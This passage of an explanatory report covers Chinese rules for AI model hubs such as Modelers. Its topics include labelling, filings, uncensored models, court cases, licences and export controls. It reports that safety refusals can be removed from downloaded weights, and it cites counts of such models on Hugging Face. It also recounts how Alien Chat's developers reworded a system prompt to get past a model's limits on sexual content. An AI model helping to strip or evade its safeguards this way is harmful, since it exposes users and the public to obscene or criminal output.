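Output from a demo also needs labels under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued with three other agencies. The methods took effect on 1 September 2025, together with the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025. Visible labels show that AI generated the content, for example with words on a picture or a spoken notice in an audio clip. Hidden labels are information stored in the file, such as the provider's name and a content number. A space that generates pictures should normally add both. Weights don't need labels because they are not generated text, pictures or sound, but sample pictures in a model card may need them.

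By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing and local offices had registered 435 applications or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than half of the filings and three quarters of the registrations dated from 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert gives a further 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April. Assuming no withdrawals, the totals by the end of April were 868 filed services and 530 registrations. ModelScope alone hosts far more models than that, so the filing system does not register every model available for download.

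Enforcement became stricter in 2026, when the CAC's campaign targeted failures to file or register, weak content filters and missing labels. Xinhua reported in July that regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, in the first phase. It is unclear from this figure how many lacked a filing. Interim rules on AI that imitates human interaction also took effect in July, according to Merits & Tree, and could affect a companion chatbot in a public space. The amended Cybersecurity Law adds a general article on AI, covering research, ethics and risk monitoring, but no filing duty for model hubs.

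Two pending texts could deal with hubs more directly. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said in July that it was speeding up work on an AI law. China Policy reports that a draft national standard on technical requirements for open-source model platforms is also under review. Its drafters include Alibaba Cloud and the OpenAtom Foundation, an open-source body co-founded by Huawei. Regulators could use the standard to judge whether a hub properly checks uploads and removes dangerous models.

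## Uncensored and foreign models on a Chinese hub

People use "uncensored" for two kinds of AI model, and Chinese law treats them differently. A politically uncensored model answers questions that Chinese models usually deflect or answer with the official line, such as what happened in Beijing in June 1989. The other kind has lost its safety refusals, so it may write sexual material or help with malware when the original would have refused.

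A model can discuss politically censored topics and still refuse harmful requests, or the reverse. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models will discuss the 1989 crackdown but are trained to refuse help with weapons. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics that Chinese authorities censor. Conversely, a Chinese model without safety refusals may still repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan, because it learned to answer with that position rather than to refuse the question.

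Users can remove a model's refusals after release because refusals are learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as its other abilities. A company that runs its own chatbot can also filter questions and answers on its servers, but a downloaded model does not include those filters.

### How common they are on open hubs

The most detailed recent count covers Hugging Face and only the second kind of model. 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), searched for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms that included Chinese and Japanese ones. The researchers also went through everything published by 15 prolific producers. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 candidates, which left 12,360 repositories connected with removing safety refusals:

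| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of those models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

Of these repositories, 38 percent were built on Chinese models, and 80 percent of those used Alibaba's Qwen family. Chinese models' share of new entries rose from 1 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models.

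An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or less than 2 percent. The two totals are not evidence of a trend, because the studies used different methods and periods, and 10a Labs separated originals from copies. Hugging Face had labeled the pages of about 17 percent of the models in the earlier study as not suitable for all audiences, but the models stayed online.

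Both counts probably omit models whose names and descriptions don't indicate the change. They are also weak evidence about Modelers, which has different users and a different legal position, although it hosts the Qwen models that many people alter.

### What Modelers is known to list

There is little dated evidence about Modelers' catalogue. In a March 2026 post, Modelers announced that it had listed four small Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, on the day of their release. The post compares the largest with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B but does not offer the OpenAI model for download.

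There is better evidence for an older foreign model, Google's t5_small, which Modelers uses as a download example in its client documentation. The hosting account is called PyTorch-NPU, which suggests that people adapting models to Ascend chips uploaded it, not Google. The example does not prove that the repository still exists.

There is no known public record of Modelers hosting or removing a model advertised as uncensored, in either sense. This does not prove a ban, because search engines may not index the catalogue well, uploaders may avoid the word, and a platform can delete a repository without announcing it. A better test would be to search the site for several terms in Chinese and English, save the results with the date, and check some weeks later which pages had disappeared. Even then, the uploaders might have deleted those pages themselves.

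### Who bears the risk

What the host and its users risk depends less on the file than on who runs it and for whom.

| | Politically uncensored model | Model without safety refusals | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | banned text in the model card or sample answers | the same, plus obscene sample pictures | the uploader, and Modelers once it knows |
| Public demo | replies that break the Interim Measures | obscene replies or help with crime | whoever built the demo, and probably Modelers |
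| Public service elsewhere | failed safety tests, or penalties for launching without filing | the same, and possible prosecution | the company running the service |

A political model offered for download is in some ways the more awkward case for Modelers. The uploader may advertise in the model card that it discusses forbidden subjects and quote examples, which gives a moderator plain text to act on. Modelers would take a considerable risk by leaving the model up after a complaint that included sample answers. The situation would be different if the card were neutral and nobody had complained, because nothing on the page would show how the model behaves.

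In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court gave developers of open-source AI some protection from civil claims. Its *Opinion on Hearing Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (最高人民法院, 2026) tells lower courts to consider the difference in how much control makers keep over open and closed models. If people who provide free, open-source code modules for AI development publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks, courts may find them not liable when someone else uses the code to infringe another person's rights. Court officials explained in an accompanying guide that free providers earn nothing from the licence and usually have little control over downstream use, as Yicai (第一财经, 2026) reported.

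It is unclear whether "code modules" include weights, and whether a hub counts as a provider alongside the developer. The lawyer You Yunting (游云庭), in *最高院出台新规* (2026), assumes that the clause can apply to open models. He found that the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B disclaim liability but do not explain the risks, and he thinks this may not be enough. The clause as he quotes it does not specify where the explanation must appear, so a thorough model card might be enough. A card warning that an uncensored model lacks refusals helps to meet the condition, but it also shows that the uploader knew what the model would do. The clause concerns civil liability and offers no defence to a criminal charge or a regulator's penalty.

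For public demos, the court's opinion makes the provider of a generative AI service liable for harm to someone's reputation or privacy if the provider fails to act promptly after proper notice. A user who maliciously prompts the model to produce the harmful content is also liable. Regulators can act without notice from an injured person, and political content usually doesn't injure a specific person who could send one.

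A company that downloads the model and builds a public chatbot on it takes on most of the risk. Neither kind of uncensored model is likely to pass the refusal tests in the national standard, so the company would have to retrain the model to refuse again.

### The Alien Chat case

The two main developers and operators of Alien Chat, a companion app, went to prison over sexual conversations between users and its AI characters. They began work on the app in May 2023 and launched it that June, according to the first judgment as described by Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报, 2026). The app used an overseas language model, which the published accounts do not name. The developers wrote and revised the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to get past the model's restrictions on sexual content. They also promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards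 for their creators.

Police detained the two in April 2024 after a user complained. By then, Alien Chat had about 116,000 registered users, some 24,000 of whom had paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan. Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618, or 29 percent, as obscene. Those 3,618 chats came from 141 of the 150 users. The sample included only paying users, so the proportion for all users may have been lower.

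Investigators, prosecutors and judges disagreed about the offence. Prosecutors charged the two with disseminating obscene material for profit, but in September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted them of producing it. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months, and both appealed. The appeal court adjourned the first hearing, in January 2026, while it considered whether to call technical experts (South China Morning Post, *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026). In a final judgment on 3 December 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the conviction to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left the sentences unchanged (Beijing News, 新京报, 2026).

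A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, gave fuller reasons for a "producing" conviction in a similar case. Six people had built a sexual chatbot and image generator, put it on an overseas platform and charged users about 170,000 yuan in total. They argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output, according to Legal Daily (法治日报, 2026). It sentenced them to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none of them appealed.

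By that test, a site that only stores weights is very different from the defendants in either case, because it does not write the system prompt, choose the characters or charge for the replies. A developer who downloads a model from Modelers and builds a service like Alien Chat would be the natural defendant. Modelers would have a weaker defence if it hosted a sexual chatbot as a public demo, featured it on the front page and left it running after complaints. The appeal court's addition of "disseminating" matters here because platforms are closer to spreading content than to producing it.

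Two other offences in China's Criminal Law fit a host better. A network operator can be prosecuted if it ignores a regulator's order to correct its security failings and illegal content then spreads widely. In serious cases, so can anyone who knowingly provides hosting or similar technical help for someone else's online crime. Both offences depend on what the host knew or was told, so a record of complaints and prompt responses would be valuable evidence for Modelers.

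### Foreign services and the block on Hugging Face

Alien Chat's use of an overseas model raises a regulatory problem separate from the conduct its developers were convicted of. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, if a generative AI service offered to the mainland from abroad does not comply with Chinese law, the CAC must notify the relevant bodies to take technical or other measures, which can include blocking access. The article is aimed at the service, so a Chinese company that runs a foreign model's weights on a server in China is an ordinary domestic provider with all the usual duties.

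Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China in 2023, as the news site Semafor reported that October. No known published order gives a reason or cites Article 20, and a site that mainly stores files is not obviously a generative AI service. Chinese developers turned to domestic hubs and to mirrors, which copy Hugging Face's files. Whether the block was still fully in place in December 2026 is unconfirmed. The client's built-in connection to Hugging Face does not settle this, because the connection may not work on every network.

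The block makes domestic copies of foreign models more useful, and no general rule forbids a Chinese hub from hosting them. Companies run into difficulty when they want to offer such a model to the public.

### Whether a public service needs a filed foundation model

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. It required providers that built a service on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to use one filed with the authorities. Foreign open-weight models had generally not been filed, so on a strict reading a public service could not use them.

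The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, appears to have dropped that sentence. A provider may therefore be able to start from an unfiled model if it can show that the training data and output meet the standard. This reading is uncertain, and a local CAC office may still expect a filed model.

A travel company in Chengdu could download gpt-oss-20b and use it to summarise internal documents without a filing. If it then put the model behind a public travel assistant that can influence public opinion, it would need a full filing rather than the lighter registration, because the assistant does not call a filed model. The company would have to answer questions about training data that OpenAI has not released, and would probably also have to retrain the model to refuse Chinese political questions. These requirements make it impractical for most small companies to offer the foreign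 model to the public, and calling a filed Qwen service would usually be cheaper and quicker.

### Licences on foreign models

The developer's licence applies separately from Chinese regulation. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which lets people use the model commercially, modify it and redistribute it as long as they keep the licence and notices and mark the files they changed. The licence does not exclude China, even though OpenAI does not offer its own services there.

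Other licences are narrower. Meta's licences for its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models require attribution and forbid certain uses. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission, a condition that affects only the largest Chinese platforms. Black Forest Labs, a German company, released its image model FLUX.1 [dev] under a non-commercial licence, so a business that wants to run it as a paid service needs another agreement.

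### Export controls on Chinese models

People abroad may also download Chinese models from Modelers. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. Technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list cannot be exported, and those on its restricted list need a licence. The proposed prohibitions include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive state data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

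According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models with restricted technology overseas but does not cover giving foreign users access through a website, app or API. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The weights of Qwen3.5, which Alibaba published months earlier, therefore look safe to keep online. A powerful new model first released on Modelers could need a licence beforehand, and it is unclear whether the developer or the hub would have to apply.

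Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. No final version was known by early December 2026, but exporters have had to register certain transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A developer planning a first open release of a model that might fall on either list would need to check that requirement before making the repository public.
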